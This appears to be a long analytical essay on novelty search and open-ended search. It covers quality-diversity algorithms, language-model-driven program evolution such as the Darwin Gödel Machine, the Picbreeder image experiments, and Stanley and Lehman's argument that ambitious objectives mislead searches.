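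The theorem rules out a method that overcomes deception on every conceivable problem. But it doesn't support dropping the objective, because it applies equally to novelty search. It also doesn't imply that all methods do equally well on the problems people work on. Most of the score assignments it averages over are patternless, with the scores of neighbouring candidates no more alike than those of distant ones. Real problems usually have some structure, and an algorithm that exploits it can do much better than one that doesn't.

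Novelty search gets its advantage from this kind of fit. The behaviour characterization provides information about how candidates relate to one another, which helps when behaviour is connected to success. Shuffling the solutions at random among the genomes would break that connection and remove the advantage.

### Whether novelty is itself an objective

Critics often say that novelty search merely replaces one objective with another. The program still scores each candidate and breeds from those with the highest scores. The recent paper *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* defines pure novelty search as maximising sparseness and calls novelty the objective that guides the search.

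Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty favours no region of the search space and is "largely orthogonal to the actual objective of the experiment". They accept that people can argue about the word "objective", but think that using it for both kinds of score hides a real difference.

Novelty does differ from a goal fixed in advance. A robot's novelty score falls as similar robots accumulate, so the search has no permanent local optimum to get stuck on.

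The claim that novelty is largely orthogonal to the goal is harder to accept. The novelty score doesn't rank robots by how close they get to the exit, but the goal still affects the choice of what to measure. Describing robots by where they stop uses some knowledge of the task, and when Lehman and Stanley described them by distance instead, the search usually failed.

### Ways of combining novelty with the goal

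*Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) points out that pure novelty search also cannot exploit the rewards it finds. A robot that walks slightly faster than its neighbours gains nothing unless the extra speed makes its behaviour look different. Lehman and Stanley acknowledged this in 2011 and suggested using an objective to refine the most promising results.

They had also begun work on a more direct remedy, minimal-criteria novelty search. The experimenter sets a basic requirement, and any candidate that fails it gets a novelty score of zero. The idea comes from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. In the open maze, a sensible criterion would be to stop somewhere inside the original boundary, which would in effect restore the missing walls. The method has difficulty at the start of a run if no candidate meets the requirement,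 because they all score zero and selection is random until one does.

The simplest mixture is a weighted sum. If f(x) measures progress towards the goal and ρ(x) is sparseness, the combined score is

F(x) = w × f(x) + (1 − w) × ρ(x)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenter chooses. The four maze robots from the earlier example show how much depends on that choice. Let f be 10 minus the distance to the goal. Robot A, stuck against the wall near the goal, has f = 8 and ρ = 1.5. Robot D, far away in new territory, has f = 0 and ρ = 5.5. With w = 0.5, A scores 4.75 and D scores 2.75, so the search heads for the dead end again. D comes out ahead only if w is below one third. The balance also drifts during a run, because novelty scores change as the archive grows while f stays the same.

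Multi-objective methods don't need a weight because they keep the two scores separate. They discard a candidate only if another is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Robots B (f = 7, ρ = 1.0) and C (f = 6, ρ = 1.5) are discarded because A meets this condition against each of them. A and D survive because each beats the other on one score. This protects unusual candidates without ignoring closeness to the goal, though part of the search effort still goes to candidates like A.

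Whether combining novelty with fitness beats novelty alone depends on the task. In Mouret's rerun of the maze experiment, the combination was more exact but slower. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough* (2011), Giuseppe Cuccu and Faustino Gomez used a task with a much larger range of possible behaviours. Novelty alone did no better than fitness, but adding novelty to fitness improved the results. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) treats the weakness of novelty alone as a general problem when behaviour spaces are vast or contain irrelevant features, and adds a fitness objective to address it.

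Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, tested a method that uses both novelty and the goal to design sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. Getting a network to sort correctly is easy because a designer can keep adding comparisons, and all 480 of their runs produced one that did. Making the network small is a deceptive goal, because reaching a better design may first require a larger network or one that makes mistakes.

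The experiments compared four methods on sorting networks with 5 to 16 inputs, running each method ten times at each size. The single-objective version gave each network one score, adding 10,000 points per mistake, 100 per layer and 1 per comparison, with lower scores better. The multi-objective version kept mistakes, layers and comparisons separate. This preserved more variety, but it also kept some useless networks, such as tiny ones that barely sorted anything. A composite version mixed a little of each aim into the others to get rid of such networks. The final version used the composite scores to pick the best 20% of networks and then bred mainly from the half of those that differed most from the rest.

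The final version found the smallest networks, and its lead over the composite version was statistically significant for most sizes above 11 inputs. In preliminary tests, adding novelty to the three separate objectives brought no comparable improvement, so novelty seems to have been useful only after the composite objectives had removed the useless variety. The comparison did not include pure novelty search, but the method has a setting that runs from no novelty to pure novelty, and Shahrzad and colleagues report that low and middle values work well.

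### MAP-Elites and quality diversity

Mixtures like these still aim at one good solution, whereas quality diversity algorithms try to produce many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* names two well-known examples, novelty search with local competition and MAP-Elites. Lehman and Stanley introduced the first in 2011. It compares a candidate's performance only with that of its nearest neighbours in behaviour. Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, a simple algorithm, in 2015.

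1. Choose a few features of behaviour and divide their possible values into cells, like the squares on a map. Choose a separate measure of quality.
2. Generate some random candidates, run each one, and put it in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two land in the same cell, keep the better.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a mutated copy of the candidate in it.
4. Run the copy, and record its behaviour and its quality.
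5. If the copy's cell is empty, put it there. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if its quality is higher.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out. The result is the whole map.

Step 5 still uses the objective, but only to compare candidates within the same cell, so a deceptive objective does far less damage because it cannot eliminate candidates in other cells. Suppose someone ran MAP-Elites on the hard maze, with stopping points as behaviour and closeness to the goal as quality. A robot in the dead end and one on the open route would occupy different cells, so the dead-end robot could never replace the other, however much closer to the goal it was. Robots within a small cell would all be about equally close to the goal anyway.

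The collection can be more useful than any single solution. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret built a map of gaits for a six-legged robot. They measured behaviour by the proportion of time each leg spent on the ground, and quality by walking speed. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried promising gaits from the map and in under two minutes found one that worked. Nobody had to predict the damage, because the map already contained fast gaits that barely used that leg.

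Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced in 2019, applies a similar idea to video games. The program groups game situations into cells by shrinking the screen to a coarse image. It picks a cell from its archive, with a bias toward those it has seldom visited. It then restores the saved state of the game and explores from there with random moves. It saves any new cell it reaches, and replaces the record of a known cell if it gets there with a higher score or by a shorter path. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do a lot before earning any points, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best result.

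Misra and Ray's program uses novelty to choose which region of the search space to examine next, then runs a conventional objective-driven search inside it. When that search finishes, the program moves on to another new region, even if the last one produced the best result so far.

### Searches run by language models

Since about 2022, researchers have used language models instead of random mutation to evolve computer programs. Changing a random character in a program usually breaks it, but a model trained on code can generate changes a programmer might make. Lehman, Stanley and others used a language model to mutate programs in a system called Evolution through Large Models. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this line of work from that system to agents that rewrite their own code.

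AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a prominent example. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic evaluator. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each modified version, and a database partly inspired by MAP-Elites stores the results and supplies earlier programs for the models to build on. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method from 1969 needs 49. DeepMind did not test a version without the evaluator, but it did test one without the evolutionary database, in which the models received the same starting program every time. That version did worse on both of the problems they tried.

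*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides more informative comparisons. Its system improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. Only the code around the model changes. The search starts with one agent in an archive and runs for 80 rounds. In each round, the system picks a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer working children. The parent examines records of its own benchmark performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

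Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. The starting agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks and 14% of the Polyglot tasks.

| Version | Agent it modifies next | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any archived agent, favouring high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best-scoring agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
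| No archive | The most recent working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement | As in the full system, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a poor test of whether objectives mislead, because it removes selection by score as well as the archive. It always builds on the latest working agent, however badly that agent scores, so one bad change can hold back everything that follows.

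The greedy version is the better comparison, because it follows the score as closely as it can. It roughly doubled the starting agent's results, so the objective did help, but it ended about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why. It includes two agents, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents, and a greedy search would have had no reason to build on either.

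The size of the gap is less certain. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so an 8-point difference is probably more than noise. But Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviation for the greedy version, and repeat runs on SWE-bench are slow because each takes about two weeks.

The experiment did not include a version that kept the archive but ignored the score. The full system doesn't measure novelty in Lehman and Stanley's sense, since it never calculates how differently two agents behave. It gives every working agent some chance of reproducing and favours those it has not yet tried much. The experiment therefore supports keeping low-scoring stepping stones, but it doesn't show how far such a search would get without the benchmark.

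Later systems have kept both parts. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues extended the method so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. They applied it to reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots as well as coding. Versions without the archive again made little or no progress. Benchmark performance still influenced the choice of parents, and in the main experiments the agents could not change the rule for choosing parents.

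*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is similar to descendant fitness probability, which Kistemaker and Whiteson could not calculate for realistic problems. A running search can estimate it from the descendants produced so far. An agent that scores poorly but has successful offspring then counts as valuable, with success still measured by the benchmark. However, the estimate is of little use for a new agent that has no descendants yet.

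Language models may also help decide which differences matter. Several recent systems ask a model whether a new result is interesting, as a stand-in for human judgement, instead of measuring distance along features an experimenter chose. This could keep a search from spending its time on trivial variations, like the robots wandering outside the open maze. It also replaces the experimenter's beliefs about what matters with whatever the model learned from its training data.

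### What "abandoning" objectives now means

Pure novelty search is still an active research topic, partly because it is simpler to study than the alternatives. For practical work, researchers mostly combine novelty with a measure of quality. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* calls it restrictive to discard objectives completely, because candidates that behave alike can differ greatly in how well they perform. Lehman and Stanley helped develop several of the combined methods, so these methods are largely a continuation of their research programme.

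Researchers have dropped the rule that a candidate must be among the closest to the goal to survive, but "abandoning objectives" overstates the change. MAP-Elites restricts competition to candidates that behave alike, and the Darwin Gödel Machine occasionally lets weak agents reproduce, but both still use a score. The greedy version's results suggest that even strict selection by score can achieve a good deal when the score is informative.

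That condition limits what we can conclude from these successes about more ambitious goals. A coding benchmark contains many tasks of varying difficulty, so a slightly better agent usually gets a slightly better score. A walking robot's speed can be measured from its first step. Lehman and Stanley's wider argument concerns goals for which no such measure exists, because nobody knows what partial progress would look like. A quality score adds little to a search for such a goal, and the search still needs some way to distinguish interesting novelty from useless novelty.

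## Picbreeder: images that were found but could not be reached as targets

Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 until around 2016, where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the software vary them. The site as a whole had no goal, and it relied on people to tell interesting novelty from useless novelty. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 9,758 images published on the site, including recognisable faces, cars and butterflies. When researchers gave the same software some of these images as targets, it usually failed to reproduce them.

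### How visitors bred the Skull

Each picture came from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The software gave the network each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and the network returned the pixel's shade. The network's units applied simple mathematical functions, each of which added some regularity to the picture. A bell-shaped curve has the same value at x and −x, so a pattern built on it has left-right symmetry. A sine wave repeats, so it produces stripes.

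A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. The software mutated the parents' networks, and recombined them if there were several, to make the next generation. It used a version of NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, so the networks started small and gradually grew. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and anyone could continue breeding from it.

The Skull, one of the best-known results, took 74 generations, counted across all the users whose choices led to it. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes ancestors that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley infer that users picked these images for their own appeal, since nothing about them suggests a skull. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) adds that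 left-right symmetry appeared well before the Skull, between generations 20 and 36. Once a network has symmetry built in, a mutation that adds one eye socket can also add the other.

Other images took similar numbers of generations. Woolley (2012) reports 90 for a butterfly and 106 for a car in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, a dissertation supervised by Stanley. New users who had nothing particular in mind often found appealing images within 10 to 30 generations, while those who wanted a specific picture often found the site frustrating.

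### The same images as targets

Woolley and Stanley made each of six Picbreeder images a target. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutation code but replaced the human user with a fitness function, and they raised the population from 15 to 150. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

The fitness function compared the candidate with the target at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels, using the shade of each pixel and the change in shade between neighbouring pixels. If such a feature has the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference between them counts as

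d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

which is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the gap widens. Fitness is 1 − E², where E is the average of d over all the features. A run succeeded if its best image scored above 0.75.

| Target | Successful runs | Generations, original | Generations, successful runs | Connections, original | Connections, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
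| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The figures for successful runs are averages, except for the Eye. Woolley and Stanley say that the threshold corresponds to an average error of 5.75%. But an error of 5.75% in every feature would score about 0.94 by their formula. The threshold was therefore probably more lenient than they state, which makes the failures more striking.

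A full run examined 4.5 million images. The users who bred the Skull saw about 1,100 along the way, although that figure excludes sessions that did not lead to the Skull.

Images that originally took more generations to discover were not always harder to reach as targets. More than half of the runs reached the Crescent, which had taken 12 generations, but none reached the Warp, which had taken five generations and a network of 12 connections. This fits poorly with the rule of thumb that more ambitious objectives are more deceptive, at least if ambition means the number of steps required.

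Woolley and Stanley were also troubled by the successes, because the copies of the two easiest images had four to five times as many connections as the originals. They attribute this to the fitness function, which rewards any small change that makes one part of the picture look more like the target, so the network accumulates separate fixes without ever developing a simple overall pattern.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. In the successful runs, NEAT had thousands of generations to add structure, whereas the three originals had at most 12. The final networks were also about the same size whatever the target. In the ten failed Skull runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the best networks had between 22 and 29 connections, about half as many as the original Skull. If patchwork alone determined size, the most complicated image should need the most patches.

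### Whether a better measure would have helped

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel is crude, and the experiment might have succeeded with a better measure of similarity. Woolley and Stanley anticipated this objection with a preliminary test, in which they gave the program the correct network structure for the Simple image and left it only five connection weights to adjust. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after 353 generations on average, so the measure could guide at least an easy search.

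Their main answer is that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made matters worse. A single user bred the original Eye in 12 generations, and the images from roughly the first seven look nothing like an eye. With a more accurate measure, the search would have been even more likely to reject those images. The one run that found the Eye again did pass through images that resembled it, and it took 4,840 generations.

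This is a good answer for measures of resemblance, but it doesn't rule out a measure that rewards something else, such as symmetry, or a different method of pursuing the same target. *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* reports that quality diversity, the approach behind MAP-Elites, "far outperforms" objective-based search at matching images bred by users. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) attribute this to the way quality diversity protects stepping stones that a greedier search would discard.

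Kumar and colleagues did even better with gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each connection's weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together. They converted each Picbreeder network into an equivalent dense one, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, then replaced the weights with random values and trained the network for 100,000 steps to match the original picture. The trained networks reproduced the Skull, the Butterfly and an apple almost perfectly. All three attempts to train the Skull's original, sparser network in the same way got stuck in local optima.

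The Skull can therefore be reached as a target. Matching its pixels was a deceptive objective for NEAT and for gradient descent on the sparse network, but not for gradient descent on the dense one. The dense network's layout came from the finished Skull, which may have helped, although the training also worked with a more conventional type of unit.

This success is limited because the training used the finished picture. Gradient descent could compute the error at every pixel only because someone had already bred the Skull. A person trying to discover something new has no such picture to compare against.

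### Choosing the target after the event

The Skull became a target only because it had already appeared. To see why this matters, suppose that a site like Picbreeder could produce 1,000 equally striking images, each with an independent 1% chance of appearing during the site's lifetime. On average, ten of them will appear, and the chance that none will is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The site is therefore almost certain to produce a striking image, but any particular image named in advance has only a 1% chance of appearing.

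A fair test of whether the objective did harm would compare how often searches with and without an objective find the Skull. Woolley and Stanley measured this only for searches with an objective. If each of their runs had a 5% chance of reaching the Skull, five times the site's chance in the example, all 20 would still fail about 36% of the time. So the 20 failures don't rule out that the objective made finding the Skull more likely. Histories of science have a similar problem, since they usually start from discoveries that were made.

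Woolley and Stanley recognise that critics could dismiss the Skull because the algorithm found it only once, and they concede that breeding it again from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person. They think researchers should judge Picbreeder by how consistently it produced interesting images, among them a dolphin, an octopus, a penguin and a candle, rather than by any particular image. They also argue that finding something once is enough, since natural evolution has never produced the same organism in two separate lineages.

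That is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it supports a different claim from the one the experiment seemed to test. It suggests that open-ended search is good at producing something worthwhile but gives little control over what that is. This makes it a good choice for someone who would be happy with any of the 1,000 images. If only one image will do, much as alignment researchers arguably need a particular result, the other 999 help only if some of them are stepping stones to it.

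### What the users contributed

Picbreeder had no overall goal, but its users had preferences. Most networks of this kind produce meaningless blobs, and the site depended on people noticing the few that looked like something. Lehman and Miikkulainen say in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* that human selection works well when quality is hard to put into a formula but easy for people to recognise. Users could also change goals. Kumar and colleagues give the example of someone breeding an egg who notices that a mutation looks like a teapot and pursues the teapot instead.

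Some of Picbreeder's success was to be expected, because its users chose which images to breed and so filled the site with images that people like. Human judgement may also improve a search that already rewards novelty. Woolley combined the two in a maze task and found solutions significantly faster than with novelty search alone.

To study what users contributed to Picbreeder, Earle and colleagues rebuilt it and replaced the users with AI models that can interpret images. The models chose parents, published images and rated them, without being given a target. The researchers ran each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run, and compared the results with the human archive and with an archive produced by random choices.

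| Who chose | Visual variety of the archive |
|---|---|
| People | 0.681 |
| AI model, default setting | 0.614 |
| AI model given 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 |
| Random choice | 0.612 |

By default, the model kept publishing slight variations of a few shapes, and its archive was hardly more varied than the random one. Telling it to adopt many different personalities helped, but 10% to 20% of the images were then uninterpretable patterns. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse. Removing the goal was evidently not enough to match what people had produced. The results also depended a good deal on who chose the images and how much the choosers differed from one another.

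The rebuilt site bred a car quite similar to one that people had found. The human line went through a face, an eye and a frog, and the model's went through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. This is only one example, and the model already had information about what cars look like, but it suggests that a general kind of image can be reached by several routes and may be much more likely to turn up again than any exact picture.

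### Same picture, different network

Woolley and Stanley also argued that how a search finds an image matters even when the image comes out right. Kumar and colleagues tested this by comparing the Picbreeder networks with their gradient-trained copies. The output of each unit in these networks can be drawn as a picture, which shows how the network builds the final image.

In the original Skull network, symmetry appears early, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the copy, the two sides match only in the final layer, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues describe the original as close to a *unified factored representation*, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the copy's representation *fractured and entangled* because it encodes the same regularity in several unconnected places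 and mixes features that should vary independently.

Changing a single connection makes the difference obvious. In the original Skull network, changing one connection opens and closes the mouth, and changing another produces a wink. In the apple network, changing one connection swings the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the copies usually break the symmetry or distort the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast when they altered random combinations of connections, so it is unlikely to depend on which ones they picked.

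Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw, and that it limits how well those models generalise, create and learn. This is a conjecture, since the detailed comparison covers only three small images. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of having an objective, because the Picbreeder networks grew from simple beginnings, guided by people who tend to like symmetry, while the copies had a fixed size and a different training method. They accept that gradual growth may have contributed. They cite the oversized networks from the 2011 experiment as a sign that open-ended search mattered more, but those networks had also evolved for far more generations.

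Most of the follow-up work extends the hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates it in causal terms, as the claim that two networks can match in everything we observe and still respond differently to an intervention. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for a practical consequence. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of an image, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back, and measured the damage to the rest of the image. The Picbreeder networks showed substantially less damage than the gradient-trained copies, provided that the variation suited the network's existing organisation. Training new networks to imitate that organisation also reduced the damage, so the benefit doesn't seem to require a network that came from an open-ended search.

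Other evidence suggests that training towards a fixed objective need not mix up independent features. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes. When the processes were independent, the trained networks used about 10 dimensions, the number needed to track each process separately, rather than the 242 needed to track them jointly. This evidence is not decisive, because the data divided unusually cleanly into parts and the study examined only the networks' internal activity, whereas Kumar and colleagues also examined the effects of changing the connections.

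In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, used gradient descent to train a network to draw the Butterfly. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal patterns, and penalised the first for patterns that the second could not reconstruct. The best resulting networks had noticeably more regular and symmetrical units, but their butterflies were slightly less accurate. Whether the method worked depended partly on the random starting weights. Sheppard and colleagues note that the 2025 paper had hinted that only an open-ended search might produce well-organised networks, but they now think gradient descent may do so too, with a suitable addition to its objective. They knew what to add because Picbreeder's users had already bred networks that showed what good organisation looks like.

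## The argument extended from algorithms to science

Lehman and Stanley's claim grew much broader between 2011 and 2015, although the main experiments behind it stayed the same. In their journal paper on the maze and the walking robot, they conclude only that "some problems are best solved by methods that ignore the objective", and add that they "would be remiss if the reader infers a message that novelty search is 'better'".

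In a book chapter from the same year, Lehman and Stanley strengthen the claim from "some" to "most". They hypothesize that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". They count novelty search as direct evidence for this and their examples from nature and culture as indirect evidence.

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend their argument to human achievement in general. They describe art, science and technology as searches through an enormous room that contains every possible thing. They argue that people are less likely to reach the greatest achievements if they make them objectives, and that the best way to make such discoveries is to have no objective at all. They exempt modest goals. The experiments had compared ways of scoring computer programs and images, so applying the claim to people requires a further argument.

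### What the book recommends for schools and science

Much of the book concerns institutions that guide their decisions by a measure of progress. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, a podcast interview, Stanley predicts that any policy for raising school test scores will stall far short of its goal, because education is too complex to improve by following one number. In the book, Stanley and Lehman suggest that teachers should try many approaches and learn from one another's. Their example is Finland, where primary teachers have more autonomy and pupils sit no standardised tests. But the study they cite for Finland's success measures it by PISA, an international comparison of test scores. That suggests a score can at least help to identify a good school system afterwards, even if it is a poor guide to building one.

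They also cite Campbell's law, which holds that people will corrupt a social measure once decisions depend on it. In their example, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the payment. The story may be apocryphal, and it illustrates a different problem from the one with the robots in the maze. The cobra breeders knew what the authorities wanted and exploited the measure, whereas the robot search went wrong by following its score as intended. Evidence that people game targets therefore doesn't show that the steps to a great discovery look unpromising.

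Stanley and Lehman want science funding to rely less on consensus. Grant panels usually back proposals that most reviewers like, which tends to exclude unusual ones. Stanley and Lehman would set aside some grant money for proposals on which experts sharply disagree.

Their case study is AI research. *Review Essay* (2026), an online essay about the book, quotes their complaint that the field judges a new algorithm by whether it beats existing ones on benchmarks or has provable advantages. They fear that an algorithm that does neither would be lost, whatever it might have led to. Since the book appeared, a benchmark has helped draw attention to one of the field's most important stepping stones, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 with record results on a translation benchmark. But nobody knows what reviewers rejected in the meantime.

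### The argument in five steps

The general argument behind these recommendations runs as follows.

1. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal do not resemble the goal.
2. Anyone who pursues an objective keeps the intermediate results that most resemble it.
3. Pursuing an ambitious objective therefore means discarding the stepping stones that lead to it.
4. Anyone who follows what is new or interesting keeps those stepping stones.
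5. Following what is new or interesting is therefore a better way to make great discoveries than setting them as objectives.

Stanley and Lehman's favourite example is the vacuum tube. In 1904, John Ambrose Fleming built the first one used in radio, a detector that converted a receiver's rapidly alternating current into direct current. Four decades later, ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable electronic computer, contained about 18,000 tubes. Someone in 1900 who wanted to build a computer and looked for similar devices would have studied mechanical calculators and ignored radio parts.

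In *The Trap of the Objective*, an interview from The OSVerse, Stanley imagines telling a group of brilliant scientists in 1850 to forget about vacuum tubes and build a computer. He thinks the world would have ended up with neither. Charles Babbage had in fact been designing a mechanical general-purpose computer since the 1830s, and he never built it, as Stanley's argument would lead us to expect. But his attempt did not stop others from studying electricity. In Stanley's version, the world also loses vacuum tubes because all the scientists are given the same objective.

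The example also shows that objectives can work at the end of the process. The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, points out that by about 1940 a computer was only two or three steps away, and people then built one deliberately to calculate trajectories during the war. Stanley accepts this. Engineers who wanted to build a computer could reason backward to the need for fast switches, and step 2 leaves out this kind of backchaining.

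### Are ambitious objectives deceptive by definition?

Stanley says on The Jim Rutt Show that all hard problems are in effect deceptive, since otherwise nobody would call them hard. The book also treats any problem without deception as trivial, because the steps to its solution would be obvious. Both claims are circular, and so is the broad definition of deception they rely on.

Some problems, however, are hard for other reasons. A six-digit combination lock has a million possible settings and gives no sign of which are nearly right, so it counts as deceptive under that definition. But it has no stepping stones to discard, and trying unusual combinations works no better than trying them in order. Step 3 needs a narrower kind of deception, in which the measure of progress ranks the needed steps below worse ones. Showing that a problem is hard does not show that it is deceptive in this way.

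Defining ambition separately, as the number of steps between the present and the goal, would keep the claim from being circular. Suppose that each necessary step has a 90% chance of looking like progress, independently of the others. All the steps will look like progress about 59% of the time on a five-step route (0.9⁵), but only about 12% of the time on a 20-step route (0.9²⁰). A strict search abandons a route as soon as one step does not look like progress, so distant goals should mislead it more often, even if most steps do resemble what they lead to. Stanley and Lehman could therefore accept a much weaker version of step 1 and keep most of their argument.

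Rutt notes that vacuum tubes were only one way to build a computer. Vannevar Bush built analogue machines from gears and axles, and engineers could also make digital computers from relays, the electrically operated switches used in telephone exchanges. Stanley replies that nearly every route to a hard goal will be counterintuitive somewhere. By the same calculation as before, one 20-step route has a 12% chance of looking like progress throughout, but with ten independent routes, the chance that at least one does is about 73%. Real routes share steps, so the true advantage would be smaller, but we still can't infer from one route's surprising history that every other route was counterintuitive too.

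This version of the claim can be tested, because it implies that goals that take more steps should be more deceptive. The Picbreeder targets did not follow this pattern, and the 90% figure is invented. Historical evidence is needed to determine how often the steps to a scientific discovery looked like progress at the time.

### The Moon landing and the size of a stepping stone

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed that the United States land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the decade. NASA did so in 1969. The landing looks like a very ambitious achievement that people planned.

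The usual reply is that the Moon was within reach by the time NASA aimed for it. Stanley and Lehman write that objectives still make sense if they are "only a stepping stone away", and *Review Essay* makes a similar argument about the Moon landing. NASA faced significant unknowns, but it could break many of the steps into engineering problems. Nobody could have done that in 1865, when Jules Verne wrote about firing people into space from a giant cannon.

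This reply is useful only if people can tell in advance which goals are near. If the only evidence that a goal was near is that the project succeeded, no planned success could count against the argument.

People did judge in advance how far existing technology was from a Moon landing. Wall's *Apollo 11* (2019) reports that by early 1961 NASA had concluded that a landing would be difficult but that no technological obstacle ruled it out. The country had just 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight when Kennedy made his speech. In *John F. Kennedy’s Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011), the space historian John Logsdon explains that the landing needed no major technological innovations, only a very expensive application of existing knowledge. Apollo cost $151 billion in 2010 dollars, more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project. Logsdon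 contrasts it with the "War on Cancer", which depended on research breakthroughs and on persuading millions of Americans to change their smoking habits. The economist John Kay likewise attributes Apollo's success to a specific, limited objective and well-understood basic science, though he adds that it required many subsidiary technologies.

These accounts suggest counting a goal as near if experts agree, before work starts, that reaching it requires no new scientific knowledge. Researchers could record such judgements for many projects and later compare how often the near and distant goals were reached. They would have to include the goals that experts wrongly thought were near, because histories of success leave those out.

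Passing this test is not the same as being one step away, though. In 1961, NASA's leaders were confident that they could reach the Moon, but they didn't know all the steps and expected to use a different method from the one they eventually used. The book doesn't define a step, so Apollo could count as one or as thousands. Rutt also thinks one step is too strict a limit. He advises entrepreneurs to look a few steps ahead and combine existing technologies with exactly one new thing.

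The test also narrows the claim. If goals like Apollo are exempt, "ambitious" has to mean something like "dependent on science that nobody has yet", which excludes much of what most people would call greatness. The narrower claim is more plausible, and it gives planners a reason to find out whether their goal depends on missing science.

### What "interesting" adds to "novel"

Novelty alone is not enough for step 4 in science, because almost any result is new in some respect. *Review Essay* gives the example of gluing a banana to an apple and predicting when they will separate. The prediction would be novel, but nobody would gain much from testing it. Lehman and Stanley had noticed the same problem in the maze. After a robot reaches the exit, the search can keep producing robots that stop in slightly different places, each of which has technically learned to do something new. They concede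 that an observer would find this underwhelming, and they leave the gap between complexity and interesting complexity to future research.

Stanley treats novelty as a second-best substitute for interestingness. On the podcast, he says that nearly everything interesting is new, but much that is new is not interesting. The book describes interesting ideas as ones that open up new possibilities. When asked in The OSVerse whether following them amounts to acting at random, Stanley answers that he draws on "my entire life experience" when he finds something interesting. He argues that this judgement is better informed than one about progress towards a distant goal, because people know their own past well but know very little about the circumstances in which they might reach the goal.

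The argument is persuasive as a defence of expert intuition. Percy Spencer, an expert on radar tubes, investigated why a chocolate bar had melted in his pocket near a working radar set, and his investigation led to the microwave oven. Others had noticed the effect before him, but Spencer judged that it was worth pursuing.

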